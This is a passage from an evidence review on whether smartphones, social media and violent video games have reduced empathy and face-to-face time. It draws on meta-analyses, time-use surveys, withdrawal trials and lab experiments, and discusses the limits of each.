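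Mahreen Khan, Amirali Minbashian and Carolyn MacCann studied trait emotional intelligence, people's own view of how well they recognise and handle emotions. They pooled 70 samples spanning 17 years, with a total of 16,917 university students in Western countries. Overall scores did not change, but scores for well-being, self-control and "emotionality" declined. Emotionality includes empathy, expressing feelings and keeping up close relationships. A fall in any of these could lower the combined score, so the decline does not directly contradict the IRI results, but it does suggest that students' emotional lives were not improving in every way. The researchers considered social media as a cause, but PsyPost's *Meta-analysis suggests that emotional intelligence is declining among college students* (2021) reports that they also listed academic pressure, obesity and less stable families.

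In China, scores on the IRI fell. Liu and Xin (2025), in *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization*, pooled 89 studies of 48,400 students between 2009 and 2019. Concern fell by 0.49 standard deviations and perspective taking by 0.50, about as much in ten years as among American students in thirty. Liu and Xin link the decline to the growth of the market economy, which they think encourages self-interest. They acknowledge that they did not test other changes, including new technology, so phones could explain the decline just as well.

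It is hard to be sure how much the Chinese students changed. The starting point is uncertain because only two of the samples, with 410 students between them, come from 2009. Before the researchers adjusted for region and type of publication, the fall in perspective taking was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Liu and Xin also cite a smaller analysis of 18 Chinese samples in which perspective taking rose between 2009 and 2015. In their own data, the largest falls were in absorption in fiction (0.76) and personal distress (0.69). All four scales fell together, which did not happen in the United States, so the Chinese students may simply have become less inclined to describe themselves as emotional.

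Taken at face value, the trends in the two countries are still hard to explain by phones alone. Smartphones spread quickly in both during the 2010s, but self-rated empathy rose in one and fell in the other. Phones might affect empathy differently in different places, depending on how people use them and what else is changing. A claim about phones would then need to include those conditions.

There is little data from after 2018. *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?* (Vitaglione and Van Allen, 2024) compared questionnaire results from 178 students with the older trend. The decline had continued on a cognitive measure of empathy but reversed on an affective one. A sample of 178 is large enough to estimate the average to within about 0.15 standard deviations. The harder problem is knowing how closely these students resemble others in the country, which the sample size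 cannot show.

*The Emotional Recession* (Freedman, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest recent data set, which covers 28,000 adults in 166 countries. It found that self-rated emotional intelligence fell every year from 2019 to 2024, by 0.22 standard deviations in total. All eight skills on the questionnaire declined, including "increase empathy", which covers recognising other people's emotions and responding to them well. The paper's headline figure is a fall of 5.79 percent, but 0.22 standard deviations on this test is only about 2 points on a scale with an average of 100, or roughly 2 percent.

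Different people took the test each year, mostly in workplace training or coaching, and the sort of person tested may have changed. Employers might, for example, have sent ambitious managers in 2019 and exhausted staff on a resilience course in 2021. The researchers balanced the sample by region, age and sex, which would not correct for that. They also all work for Six Seconds, which sells the test. Even so, scores fell on every skill, as one would expect if the pandemic had worn people down, and Freedman and colleagues mainly interpret the fall that way. The decline began before ChatGPT was released, and only the last two years of data come after the release. The timing does not suggest that chatbots caused the decline, but the series is too short to rule out an effect.

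### What other people see

Self-ratings don't show whether anyone's behavior changed, and teachers are better placed to notice. *Kids These Days* (Downey and Gibbs, 2020) compared two large national groups of American children, one that started kindergarten in 1998 and one that started in 2010. Teachers and parents rated each child on skills such as making and keeping friends, from kindergarten to about age eleven. If screens were damaging children's ability to get along, the later group should have had lower ratings.

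Children's social skills did not fall, even after the sociologists accounted for family background and screen time. "If you look closely at the results, they are slightly increasing," Gibbs said in BYU's *Is too much screen time for kids making it harder to talk*. Within each group, children who spent a lot of time on screens developed much like those who spent little, but those who went on gaming sites or social networks many times a day had lower social skills. These children may have been lonely or awkward before they went online. But the pattern is also what one would expect if harm were confined to a minority of heavy users, and an average across all children could easily miss that harm.

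Teachers' ratings share a weakness with self-ratings. A teacher compares a six-year-old with other children she has known recently, so her standard might fall if all children became less considerate. Getting along with classmates also takes more than empathy. A popular child may be confident or funny without being especially kind.

Experiments with money avoid the problem of shifting standards, because a dollar given away in 1970 is recorded the same way as one given away in 2010. Suppose four strangers receive $10 each, and each can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player who puts in a dollar gets back only 50 cents, so each does best by keeping everything. But if all four put in everything, they each leave with $20. Researchers have run such games, called social dilemmas, since the 1950s.

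Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, collected the American results from 1956 to 2017. The data came from 511 experiments, according to Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*, and the estimated rate of cooperation among young adults rose from 0.38 to 0.46. In the game above, that would be like the average contribution rising from $3.80 to $4.60. The rise is small, but cooperation ought to fall in a society that is losing its concern for others.

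This rise in cooperation doesn't show that empathy rose, because people contribute for many reasons, including fairness and the hope that others will do the same. Cooperation rose along with city living, wealth, inequality and the share of people living alone. Paul Van Lange, one of the researchers, suggests that people in anonymous cities gradually learn to extend to strangers the cooperation they once kept for friends. But Turkle is concerned about friends and families, and these games would not detect whether someone who became more generous to strangers was also giving less attention to a sister at dinner.

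*The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 254 studies from 1999 to 2019, with 29,249 participants, and found that cooperation rose more than in the United States, and in less time. Wider internet access was one of the changes that accompanied the rise. In the decade when Chinese students were rating themselves as less empathic, young Chinese adults in experiments were becoming more cooperative. At least one of these trends is therefore a poor guide to whether people were treating one another worse, and the experiments have an advantage over self-ratings because they recorded what people did.

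### Why decline seems obvious in any decade

Many people would find these results hard to believe because they are sure that others have become colder. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert examined this belief in *The illusion of moral decline* (2023). They collected 177 questions about whether people were becoming less honest, kind or moral, which pollsters had asked more than 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of the questions, most people said that morality had declined. People in dozens of other countries said the same about their own countries.

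Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at questions about the present, such as whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before or had recently helped a stranger. The answers barely changed over time, though they should have become more negative if morality had been declining for 70 years. When asked to guess how cooperation in social dilemma games had changed, people thought it had fallen, but Yuan and colleagues had found that it rose.

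Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the impression of decline to two familiar biases. News and gossip are mostly about people behaving badly, and unpleasant memories lose their emotional force faster than pleasant ones. Together these make the present look worse than the past in any year, whether or not anything has declined. If they are right, the impression should be weaker when people think about friends and relatives, whom they know from experience and not from the news, and their studies found that it is. The impression forms especially easily about young people. Konrath reports that almost half of television stories about young people show them in a bad light, and in one experiment reading such stories raised older adults' self-esteem.

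This undermines one piece of support for the original finding. In the 2010 press release, Konrath said that Americans in nationally representative samples had noticed changes in other people's kindness over a similar period, which seemed to confirm what students had reported about themselves. But if Americans report declining kindness in every decade, their reports from the 2000s add almost no support for the finding.

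Empathy may still have declined. Mastroianni and Gilbert show that the belief that kindness is fading is poor evidence, because people hold it whether or not it is true. They have better evidence that everyday treatment of others held steady until about 2020. But their questions were about conduct in general and did not cover whether friends listen as closely as they once did, which could change without anyone feeling disrespected. Their data also don't cover the years in which people began to confide in chatbots.

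Mistaken pessimism about how much other people care also has consequences. Zaki told CNN that students who underestimated how much their classmates cared were less willing to start conversations or confide in anyone, and became lonelier over time. People who keep hearing that phones have destroyed empathy might put their phones away and talk to someone, but they might also decide that nobody would listen.

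## Do phones and social media replace time spent face to face?

Young people in the United States and Europe spend far less time with friends in person than people their age did twenty years ago. Americans' time alone was already rising before smartphones existed. It rose faster once most people had one, and the pandemic pushed it up again. That timing makes phones a plausible cause, but other things changed in the same years. Trials that take away phones or social media test the idea more directly, and participants spend only some of the freed time with others.

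### How much time people spend together

The best record of time spent face to face is the American Time Use Survey. Every year since 2003, interviewers have phoned thousands of Americans and asked what they did the previous day, where and with whom. The survey counts people as alone if nobody else is in the room, even during a video call. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waking hours spent alone or with others, by selected characteristics*, Americans aged 15 and over were alone for 6.8 of their 15 waking hours in 2025 and with other people for 7.3. Those aged 20 to 24 were alone for 5.5 hours, and those aged 75 and over for 8.3.

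Young people still spend more time with others than old people do, but their time with others has fallen more. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) reports that average time spent socialising fell from 45 minutes a day to 35 over twenty years, and from an hour to 35 minutes among 15- to 24-year-olds. People aged 65 and over now socialise for about as long, 34 minutes a day, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes*. These figures count only time when socialising was the main activity, so they leave out a meal or a game of football with friends. Total time with friends also fell among 18- to 29-year-olds, from 12.8 hours a week in 2010 to 6.5 in 2019 and 4.2 in 2020, and has been about 5 since, according to Grant Bailey, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, a family-policy think tank.

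The table shows the American diaries alongside a European survey of how often people got together with friends. The American figures come from Atalay (2024), *A twenty-first century of solitude?*, and exclude time at work. The European figures cover 21 countries and come from the OECD's *Trends in social connections*.

| Measure | Mid-2000s | 2010s | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults: share of time alone | 43.5% (2003) | 48.7% (2019) | 49.7% |
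| US adults under 50 | 38.9% | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| US adults 50 and over | 51.0% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| US adults: share of time with people from other households | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Europeans who see friends daily | 21% (2006) | 16% (2015) | 12% |
| Europeans aged 16–24 who see friends daily | 53% | 44% | 36% |

Between 2003 and 2022, the time Americans spent with people outside their household fell from about two and a half hours a day to just over an hour and a half. Their time with household members fell very little.

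Some of the change came before smartphones. Atalay estimates that the share of time Americans spent alone rose by 4 percentage points between 1965 and 2003, or about a tenth of a point a year. From 2003 to 2019 it rose three times as fast. *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones* (Peng and Bauldry, 2025) used the same diaries and found that the rise probably sped up in the mid-2010s, when smartphones were becoming universal. In Europe, the share of young people who met up daily fell by 9 percentage points between 2006 and 2015. That period includes both the last year or so before the iPhone and the years when smartphones spread fastest.

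During the pandemic, Americans' time with people from other households fell about as much in three years as it previously had in a decade. About two-fifths of the total fall came after 2019. Comparisons that end in 2020 therefore make the longer trend look steeper than it was. The best-known one, in HHS's *National Trends for Social Connection*, shows Americans' time with friends falling by 20 hours a month between 2003 and 2020. It draws on *US trends in social isolation, social engagement, and companionship* (Kannan and Veazie, 2022), which found that the pandemic worsened a decline already under way. But people did not go back to their old habits when the pandemic ended. According to Our World in Data's *Young Americans spend much more time alone*, Americans aged 15 to 29 spent about 45 percent more time alone in 2023 than in 2010.

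An ageing population accounts for part of the rise, since older people spend more time alone. When Atalay adjusted for age, sex and race, the increase from 2003 to 2022 shrank from about 6 points to 4.8. Peng and Bauldry stress that a person's age matters more than the year, and they estimate that a woman of 79 spends 160 more minutes a day alone than a woman of 35. But after adjusting for age and generation, they still found that time alone rose by 42 minutes a day for women and 25 for men.

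More time alone does not necessarily mean that more people are isolated. Society Today's *A Comprehensive Look at Two Decades of Social Isolation in America (2003-2022)* quotes a researcher, Roth, who found "minimal evidence" in the same diaries that isolation grew outside the pandemic. A man who now eats alone three nights a week instead of two has lost some company without becoming isolated. That loss may still matter for empathy if people learn empathy by being with others.

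### Displacement and its rivals

Phones could reduce time spent face to face in two ways. A teenager might spend an hour on TikTok that she would otherwise have spent visiting a friend. Or a few messages might satisfy her wish for company enough that she doesn't feel like going out, even when she has time.

One rival theory is that online contact adds to contact in person. People use group chats to arrange dinners and keep up friendships that would have lapsed after a move. Another is that people go online because they already lack company. Pandya (2026), in *All by myself*, found that 16 percent of young British adults who were online almost all the time were often lonely, compared with 12 percent of the rest. Displacement could explain that gap, but so could lonely people going online more.

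For most adults, the European survey is consistent with phones and social media replacing time spent face to face. As fewer people met friends daily, the share who contacted friends daily by phone, text or internet rose from 24 percent in 2006 to 28 percent in 2022. Among 16- to 24-year-olds, the share who saw friends every day fell by 8 percentage points between 2015 and 2022, but the OECD found no significant change in the share who contacted them remotely. If screens displaced young people's meetings in those years, they probably did so with something other than conversation, perhaps videos, games or posts by strangers, which the survey doesn't count as contact.

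In 2019 the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues reported two seemingly conflicting patterns in surveys of millions of American teenagers. Teenagers who used social media more also saw their friends more, as they would if online contact led to more meetings. Yet each new generation used social media more than the last and met in person less. These patterns can both be true. Sociable teenagers do more of both, so differences between individuals mostly reflect how sociable they are. But when a whole class spends its evenings online, even its most sociable member has fewer people to meet. If social media reduces time together mainly by changing what whole groups do, trials that take phones from scattered individuals will underestimate the effect.

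Other things besides phones also changed. Pandya's British diaries show that men aged 18 to 29 spent about six and a half waking hours a day alone in 2023, two hours more than in 2014–15. Women of the same age spent about five, an hour and a half more. Among women over 60 and men over 70, time alone fell by an hour or more. Paid work, much of it at home, made up an hour and a half of the young men's extra two hours. Young adults' leisure with other people rose by a quarter of an hour.

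Diaries miss a lot of phone use, though, because people tend to write down "ate lunch" without mentioning that they were also on their phone. By other measures, Britons aged 18 to 24 spend more than six hours a day online, about three hours more than people of roughly that age record as screen time in diaries. Pandya's comparison also starts in 2014, when most young Britons already owned a smartphone, so it misses any effect phones had before then.

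Remote work cannot explain the longer American trend, because Atalay excluded working hours. Americans also did not work alone more between 2010 and 2019. That changed in the pandemic, and the change has lasted. In 2025, 35 percent of people who worked on a given day did at least part of that work at home, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026).

Atalay found that Americans spent most of their extra time alone at home watching television and, in the last few years, playing video games. Time alone still rose substantially after he allowed for every activity that might plausibly involve socialising online. The rise was much larger among people with no college education (7.5 points by 2019) than among graduates (2.8 points), although graduates had taken up smartphones earlier. If phones caused the rise, something else must explain why it was smaller among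 early adopters. Perhaps less-educated people use phones differently, or have less money for going out. Pandey lists other possible causes, including bigger homes, food delivery, and the closure of libraries, coffee shops and churches.

### The first test of the internet

Researchers earlier debated the same question about the home internet. In the mid-1990s, Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection, and followed 169 people in 73 households for one to two years. Those who went online more talked less with their families, reported smaller social circles, and became slightly lonelier and more depressed. The team called its 1998 paper *Internet Paradox* because the participants had used the internet largely to communicate.

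Every family had the internet, so Kraut could only compare heavier users with lighter ones. In 2002 his team reported that, after three years, most of the harm had faded among 208 of the original participants. A second group of 406 people, who had recently bought a computer or a television, generally did better the more they went online. Extraverts and people with plenty of social support gained the most, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse.

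The participants may have learned to use the internet better, or it may have become more useful as their friends joined it. Either way, a forecast based on only the first year or two would have been wrong, and the same could be true of forecasts based on early studies of chatbots. But the comparison with phones is limited, because Kraut's families shared a desktop computer that they didn't take to meals, and it had no feed ranked for engagement.

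### What people do when they lose access

If phones replace time spent face to face, people who give them up should see more of one another. In autumn 2018, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow ran a month-long trial of leaving Facebook. Leaving freed about an hour a day for the average participant. People spent less time online overall rather than moving that hour to other sites. They reported spending more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family.

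That is direct evidence for displacement, but spending more time with other people was only one of several ways participants used the hour. Participants also estimated their own time use, knowing that they had quit and perhaps feeling that they should have used the time well.

In a later trial, Noah Castelo, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 volunteers to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks but still allowed calls and texts. Average phone use roughly halved, from 314 minutes a day to 161. People said they spent more time socialising in person, exercising and being outdoors, and these changes partly explained why they felt better. But only a minority kept the block on for most of the two weeks, and people who volunteer for such a trial may be unusually willing to replace phone time with other activities.

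The researchers did not find in either trial that people spent all the time they got back with other people. In 2019, Jeffrey Hall, who studies friendship at the University of Kansas, and colleagues reported on a long-running survey of American adults. They found no sign that those who took up social media went on to see other people less. So displacement among adults seems to be real but partial, and too weak to show up in every data set.

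School phone bans remove phones from a whole group at once, so if phones displace time together, the effect should be easier to see there. The Dutch government told secondary schools to keep phones out of class from 2024. In an official evaluation, staff at most schools said the social atmosphere had improved, but there was no comparison group. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 secondary schools in England and found that pupils at schools with strict rules used their phones less during the school day. Over the whole day, they used them about as much as pupils at the other schools, and their mental well-being was no better. Goodyear's team did not measure time with friends, and school bans can do little about phone use in the evening.

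Australia has tried the broadest measure, a law that since 10 December 2025 has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and about three months after. The children reported seeing friends and family in person about as often as before, and two-thirds said the law had not affected them.

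This is weak evidence against displacement, because most of the children never lost access. The share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell only from 52 to 42 percent, and half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked their age. Researchers at the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85 percent of under-16s still used the restricted platforms (Xinhua, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, 2026). The eSafety survey had no comparison group, and its two rounds took place at different times in the school year. Some of the time also moved to messaging and online gaming, which children reported doing more.

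Children's beliefs about their peers changed faster than their behaviour. The share who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 percent, and fewer thought those without it were missing out. If teenagers stay on social media mainly because everyone else does, this change in beliefs could matter more in the long run than the accounts closed so far. But the eSafety Commissioner doubts that new beliefs will change behaviour for long unless platforms enforce the age limit.

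### A phone on the table

Phones might also make people feel less connected when they do spend time together. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein tested this in the two 2013 experiments that Turkle cites. In the first, 37 pairs of strangers talked for ten minutes about something interesting that had happened to them in the past month. The researchers left a phone nearby for half the pairs and a notebook for the other half. The phone belonged to neither person, and nobody used it. Pairs with a phone nearby still felt less close and rated their new relationship lower.

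In the second experiment, with 34 pairs, the researchers also varied the topic. The phone made little difference to small talk, but when the topic was meaningful, it lowered trust, closeness and how much empathy people felt from their partner. The empathy score was a rating of a partner after ten minutes, so it can't show that anyone became less able to empathise.

Later attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. Teams led by Ryan Allred (2017) and John Crowley (2018) found that having a phone in the room did not by itself make a conversation worse, though in the 2017 study people who remembered seeing one were less satisfied. Claudia Linares and Anne-Laure Sellier (2021) tested about 350 people, more than twice as many as both original experiments combined, and found no effect on how the partners felt about each other. The original samples were so small that only a large effect would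 have reached statistical significance, so the first results may well have been due to chance. An idle phone may also have seemed more intrusive in 2013 than it did once almost everyone had one.

A larger study in coffee shops seems to support the original finding. Shalini Misra and colleagues (2016) watched 100 pairs and noted whether either person put a device on the table or held one. Pairs with a device out reported less empathic concern from each other. But people chose whether to take out a phone, and someone bored with a companion is more likely to reach for one.

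The evidence is better when people have their own phones and can use them. Ryan Dwyer, Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn (2018) sent about 300 people to eat at a restaurant with friends or family and randomly chose which tables would keep their phones out. People at those tables felt more distracted and enjoyed the meal slightly less. Kushlev and colleagues (2019) left pairs of strangers together in a waiting room, some with their phones and some without. Observers who coded the recordings found that people with phones smiled less and gave fewer smiles that crease the eyes. This result is based on observed behavior rather than anyone's opinion of the conversation, but it concerns strangers with nothing to do, who have more reason to look at a phone than two friends catching up.

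Smiles and enjoyment are not empathy, and one slightly duller dinner does no harm. Turkle worries about the effect of thousands of them, especially on children whose parents keep glancing at their phones. None of these experiments lasted longer than a meal, so they could not test for that cumulative effect.

### Does time face to face build empathy?

Less time together would lower empathy only if people need that time to develop or maintain it. Developmental psychologists have good reasons to think children do. A child has to win and keep her friends in a way she doesn't with her parents. When two friends fall out, neither has authority over the other, so each has to work out what the other thinks. *Linking Parent–Child and Peer Relationship Quality to Empathy in Adolescence* (Boele, Van der Graaff and colleagues, 2019) pooled 70 studies and found that adolescents with better relationships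 showed more empathy. The link was small for relationships with parents, and small to moderate for those with friends, siblings and romantic partners.

The studies measured empathy and relationship quality at the same time, so empathy may just as well have led to good relationships as resulted from them. Boele and colleagues cite research in which more empathic adolescents later had more supportive friendships. They also pooled measures of relationship quality, such as warmth and conflict, rather than hours spent together. Two close friends who meet once a week may learn more from each other than classmates who spend every afternoon together in silence.

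American trends suggest that time spent with friends does not by itself determine empathy. By Bailey's figures, young adults' time with friends halved between 2010 and 2019. Over almost the same years, college students' ratings of their own empathy rose. Students live among people their own age, so they may have lost less time with friends than other young adults did, and self-ratings are imperfect. Still, if empathy depended closely on time with friends, a loss that large should have had some visible effect.

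Only the camp study behind Turkle's claim of a five-day recovery comes close to an experiment on face-to-face time and empathy. Yalda Uhls and colleagues (2014) studied children of about 11 or 12 from a school in California. Fifty-one spent five days at an outdoor education camp that allowed no screens, while 54 stayed at school and carried on as usual. At the beginning and end of the week, both groups named the emotions in 48 photographs of faces and described how people felt in short filmed scenes.

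On the photographs, the campers' average number of mistakes fell from 14.0 to 9.4. The children who stayed at school also improved, from 12.2 to 9.8, presumably because they had taken the test before. Practice could therefore account for about half of the campers' improvement, leaving a difference of about 2.2 photographs out of 48. On the filmed scenes, the campers' scores rose from 26 to 31 percent, and the other group's did not change.

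Even that difference may not be due to the camp. Uhls and colleagues did not assign children to the two groups at random. The campers did worse on the photographs at the start, and by the end of the week the two groups made almost the same number of mistakes. People who start with unusually bad scores tend to improve on a second try whatever happens in between.

If the camp did help, it isn't clear why. The children lost their screens, but they also hiked, slept away from home and worked in teams all day with their classmates. Any of these might sharpen a child's attention to faces. Uhls and colleagues tested how well the children recognised other people's feelings, which is close to perspective taking, but not whether they cared about those feelings. They also did not retest the children after they got their phones back. A better trial would send randomly chosen classes to the same camp,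 let half of them keep their phones, and test everyone again a few months later.

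## Does social media use make a person less empathic?

Teenagers who use social media more tend to rate themselves as slightly more empathic. In one large American survey, adults who used it more rated themselves as less empathic, but that link largely disappears when researchers pool the studies of adults. Compulsive use may differ from heavy use, and researchers know much less about compulsive use.

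### Heavier users and lighter users

Vossen and Valkenburg (2016), in *Do social media foster or curtail adolescents' empathy?*, surveyed 942 Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 14 twice, a year apart. Those who used social media more at the start had larger increases in both cognitive empathy (understanding their peers' feelings) and affective empathy (sharing those feelings).

Rising scores would mean little by themselves, since empathy tends to grow between late childhood and adolescence, according to *Rethinking empathy development in childhood and adolescence*. What counts is whether heavier users gained more than lighter users who started from the same level. In simplified form, researchers test this by fitting an equation:

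empathy₂ = *a* × empathy₁ + *b* × use₁ + error

The subscripts stand for the first and second survey. If *b* is positive, heavier users later scored higher on empathy than lighter users who began with the same score. So the Dutch result can't simply mean that empathic children like social media more. But a 12-year-old who is becoming more sociable may message her friends more and get better at understanding them, without the messages causing the improvement. Pacific Standard's *Can Facebook Foster Adolescents' Empathy?* reports that Vossen and Valkenburg called their study the first longitudinal one of its kind and said it needed replication.

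American adults showed the opposite pattern. In *Empathy, Narcissism, Alexithymia, and Social Media Use*, Martingano, Konrath and colleagues (2022) asked 1,253 of them how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Those who checked more scored lower on empathy, particularly cognitive empathy. Heavier users were also worse at recognising emotions in photographs of faces, a test given to some participants, so the result does not rest on self-ratings alone. However, heavier users scored higher on personal distress, the tendency to become upset by other people's emotions. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Martingano points out that this kind of distress does not lead people to help.

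Few studies were available when Guan and colleagues published *Social Media Use and Empathy* (2019), which they called a "mini meta-analysis". Martingano and colleagues later pooled the studies available to them and found that heavier use went with higher empathy in Europe and among under-18s, but they found no meaningful link in the United States or among adults. With so few studies, age and country are hard to separate. If most of the European studies surveyed teenagers, for instance, the apparent difference between continents could be a difference between ages.

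The newest synthesis covers only teenagers. Researchers at Georgia State University combined 13 studies of more than 10,000 adolescents, aged about 16 on average, and found a small positive link between social media use and overall empathy, according to *Experts challenge idea that social media harms teen empathy* (2026). This is some evidence against the view that social media generally makes teenagers less empathic.

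### Compulsive use is not the same as heavy use

Claims about addictive design are partly about people who use an app more than they want to. Hours of use alone do not identify these people, so researchers use questionnaires to ask about signs of "problematic use", such as failed attempts to cut down.

Accorinti, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Engagement and Usage Patterns, Mental Health Comorbidities, and Empathic Measures*, gave two such questionnaires, the IRI and the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test to 362 Italians aged 11 to 18 (147 psychiatric patients and 215 healthy schoolchildren). The table shows their correlations beside the earlier results, using the Social Media Use Disorder Scale, which was the one of the two questionnaires that correlated more strongly with perspective taking.

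| Study | Participants | Measure of use | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vossen and Valkenburg | 942 Dutch adolescents | Frequency | Greater gains with more use | Greater gains with more use |
| Martingano and colleagues | 1,253 American adults | Frequency | Lower with more use | Lower, but less clearly |
| Accorinti and colleagues | 147 Italian patients | Problem score | −0.21 (perspective taking) | +0.20 |
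| Accorinti and colleagues | 215 healthy Italian pupils | Problem score | No significant link | +0.17 |

The correlation of −0.21 is modest, since patients' rank on problematic use accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in their rank on perspective taking. The positive correlations for affective empathy are less encouraging than they look, because Accorinti and colleagues counted personal distress as part of it. Among patients, distress alone correlated with problematic use at 0.30. Patients who used social media more compulsively may have been more easily upset by other people's feelings without caring more about them. Scores on the Eyes test had no meaningful link with problematic use.

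Adolescents above the scale's cut-off for problematic use scored 0.42 standard deviations lower on perspective taking than everyone else. But all of them were psychiatric patients, while most of those below the cut-off were healthy, so the patients' illnesses could explain some or all of the gap.

The Italian results also show that use and problematic use do not always rise together. More girls than boys used social media (95 percent against 87), but girls' problem scores were no higher. Adolescents who reported more hours did tend to have higher problem scores. Accorinti and colleagues did not compare hours with empathy, so contrasting the effects of use and problematic use requires comparing different groups of teenagers. More compulsive use went with weaker perspective taking in the Italian sample, while more use went with slightly higher empathy among other teenagers.

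Research on mental health has produced a similar split. Pedro (2026), in *Social media and young people's mental health*, describes a Swedish study that followed more than 3,000 young people for five years. Hours on social media did not predict their later mental health after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports on a five-year study of over 11,000 American adolescents in which compulsive use and depressive symptoms appeared to reinforce each other, especially among girls. These findings concern mental health rather than empathy, but both suggest that total hours can be a poor guide to which young people are struggling.

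A critic of addictive design can accept the small positive link between social media use and teenagers' empathy, and argue that the harm falls on a minority who use it compulsively. The critic would still need to show that the compulsion came first, because a teenager who finds other people's distress overwhelming might retreat into her phone. The questionnaires could also create part of the link with compulsive use, since one includes a question about using social media to forget personal problems, and people who upset easily have more reason to do that. A better test would give some compulsive users, chosen at random, a tool for limiting their use, and measure the whole group's empathy before and after.

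### Why these correlations could mislead

Less empathic people may simply use the apps differently. In the American survey, heavier users also reported more narcissism and more difficulty recognising their own emotions. Someone who craves admiration has a reason to keep checking whether people have liked his photograph, and he may have had just as little interest in others before he opened an account. Martingano suggests that culture also matters, citing a comparison in which Americans posted more about their personal achievements on Facebook than Turkish users did. The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) explains that most research on social media and health relies on surveying people only once, which makes it hard to establish cause and effect.

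People are also bad at reporting how much they use their phones. The psychologist Melissa Hunt told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that teenagers "probably have no idea" how long they spend on social media, even if they want to answer honestly. Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared people's reports with logs from their devices, and found a correlation of only 0.38. Errors of that size can hide a real link. If the true correlation between use and empathy were −0.20, and people's errors were unrelated to their empathy, a survey would find a correlation of only about −0.08 (−0.20 × 0.38). Errors that depend on personality could also create a link where none exists, for example if conscientious people feel guilty about their phones and overestimate their use.

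How researchers measure social media use can change what they find. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (2026), a review of longitudinal studies, found a stronger link between social media and positive development in studies that measured use objectively.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. Suppose that social media raises empathy by 0.05 standard deviations in 90 teenagers out of 100 and lowers it by 0.45 in the other ten. The average change is zero, even though ten teenagers have lost a fair amount of empathy. Nobody has yet measured such differences well for empathy, but they are common for mood. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week and found that 46 percent felt better after browsing social media, 10 percent felt worse and the rest felt no different. *The Link between Social Media and Adolescent Mood* (Antwi,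 Stone and colleagues, 2026) pooled 21 studies that used the same method. The average effects were small and not statistically significant, but they varied widely.

Combining different groups can reverse a result. Among all 362 Italian adolescents, those with higher problem scores were slightly less prone to becoming absorbed in fictional characters (−0.13), but among the patients alone, those with higher scores were slightly more prone to it (+0.17).

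### Do violent games dull empathy?

Social media might also reduce empathy if repeatedly seeing suffering or violence there weakens people's response to it. This proposed effect is called desensitisation. Violent video games are the best-studied case, because researchers can randomly assign people to play them or not.

Nicholas Carnagey, Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman (2007) had 257 students play either a violent or a non-violent game for 20 minutes, then showed them ten minutes of real violence, including fights and shootings. Those who had played the violent game had lower heart rates and sweated less while they watched. Anderson and colleagues (2010) later pooled 136 papers on violent games, covering about 130,000 people. Most of the papers were about aggression, but Anderson and colleagues found a correlation of just under −0.2 in those on empathy and desensitisation, and they concluded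 that violent games cause a loss of empathy.

Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn (2010) objected that Anderson's team had included weak measures and an unrepresentative set of unpublished studies, and had relied too much on simple correlations. Boys, for example, play more violent games than girls and rate themselves as less empathic, so violent gaming and low empathy would be correlated even if games had no effect. The team controlled for sex in some analyses, but a violent home or an aggressive temperament could create a misleading correlation in the same way. In 2017, Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that journals' preference for positive results had inflated estimates of the short-term effects on aggressive behaviour and feelings, a criticism that bears only indirectly on empathy.

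A calmer body also doesn't necessarily mean less empathy. A surgeon's heart may stop racing at the sight of blood, yet she may care about her patients as much as ever. Carnagey's experiment found a weaker physical reaction a few minutes after a game, but it could not show that players cared less or that the change lasted.

In a later experiment, Simone Kühn and colleagues (2018) assigned 77 adults to play *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which players can shoot or run over passers-by, to play the life-simulation game *The Sims 3*, or to play nothing. The two gaming groups were to play for at least half an hour a day for two months. The violent game produced no meaningful change in aggression or empathy, either at the end or two months later. In a companion study, Kühn's team scanned participants' brains as they looked at pictures of painful situations and found no sign that the violent game had blunted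 their response.

Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues (2023) improved the comparison by using one game for everybody. They recruited 89 young men with little experience of violent games and had them play *Grand Theft Auto V* for seven hours over two weeks. Half played a violent version, and half played one with the violence removed. Before and after the two weeks, the men lay in a scanner while they watched another person receive painful electric shocks and looked at violent pictures. Those who had played the violent version responded to the other person's pain about as strongly as the rest.

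These trials are better evidence about cause than the surveys, but they tested adults over weeks, while critics worry most about children over years. The trials were also small. A correlation of −0.19 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between two equal groups, which a trial with about 45 people in each group could miss. The results do suggest that a large loss of empathy after some weeks of play is unlikely.

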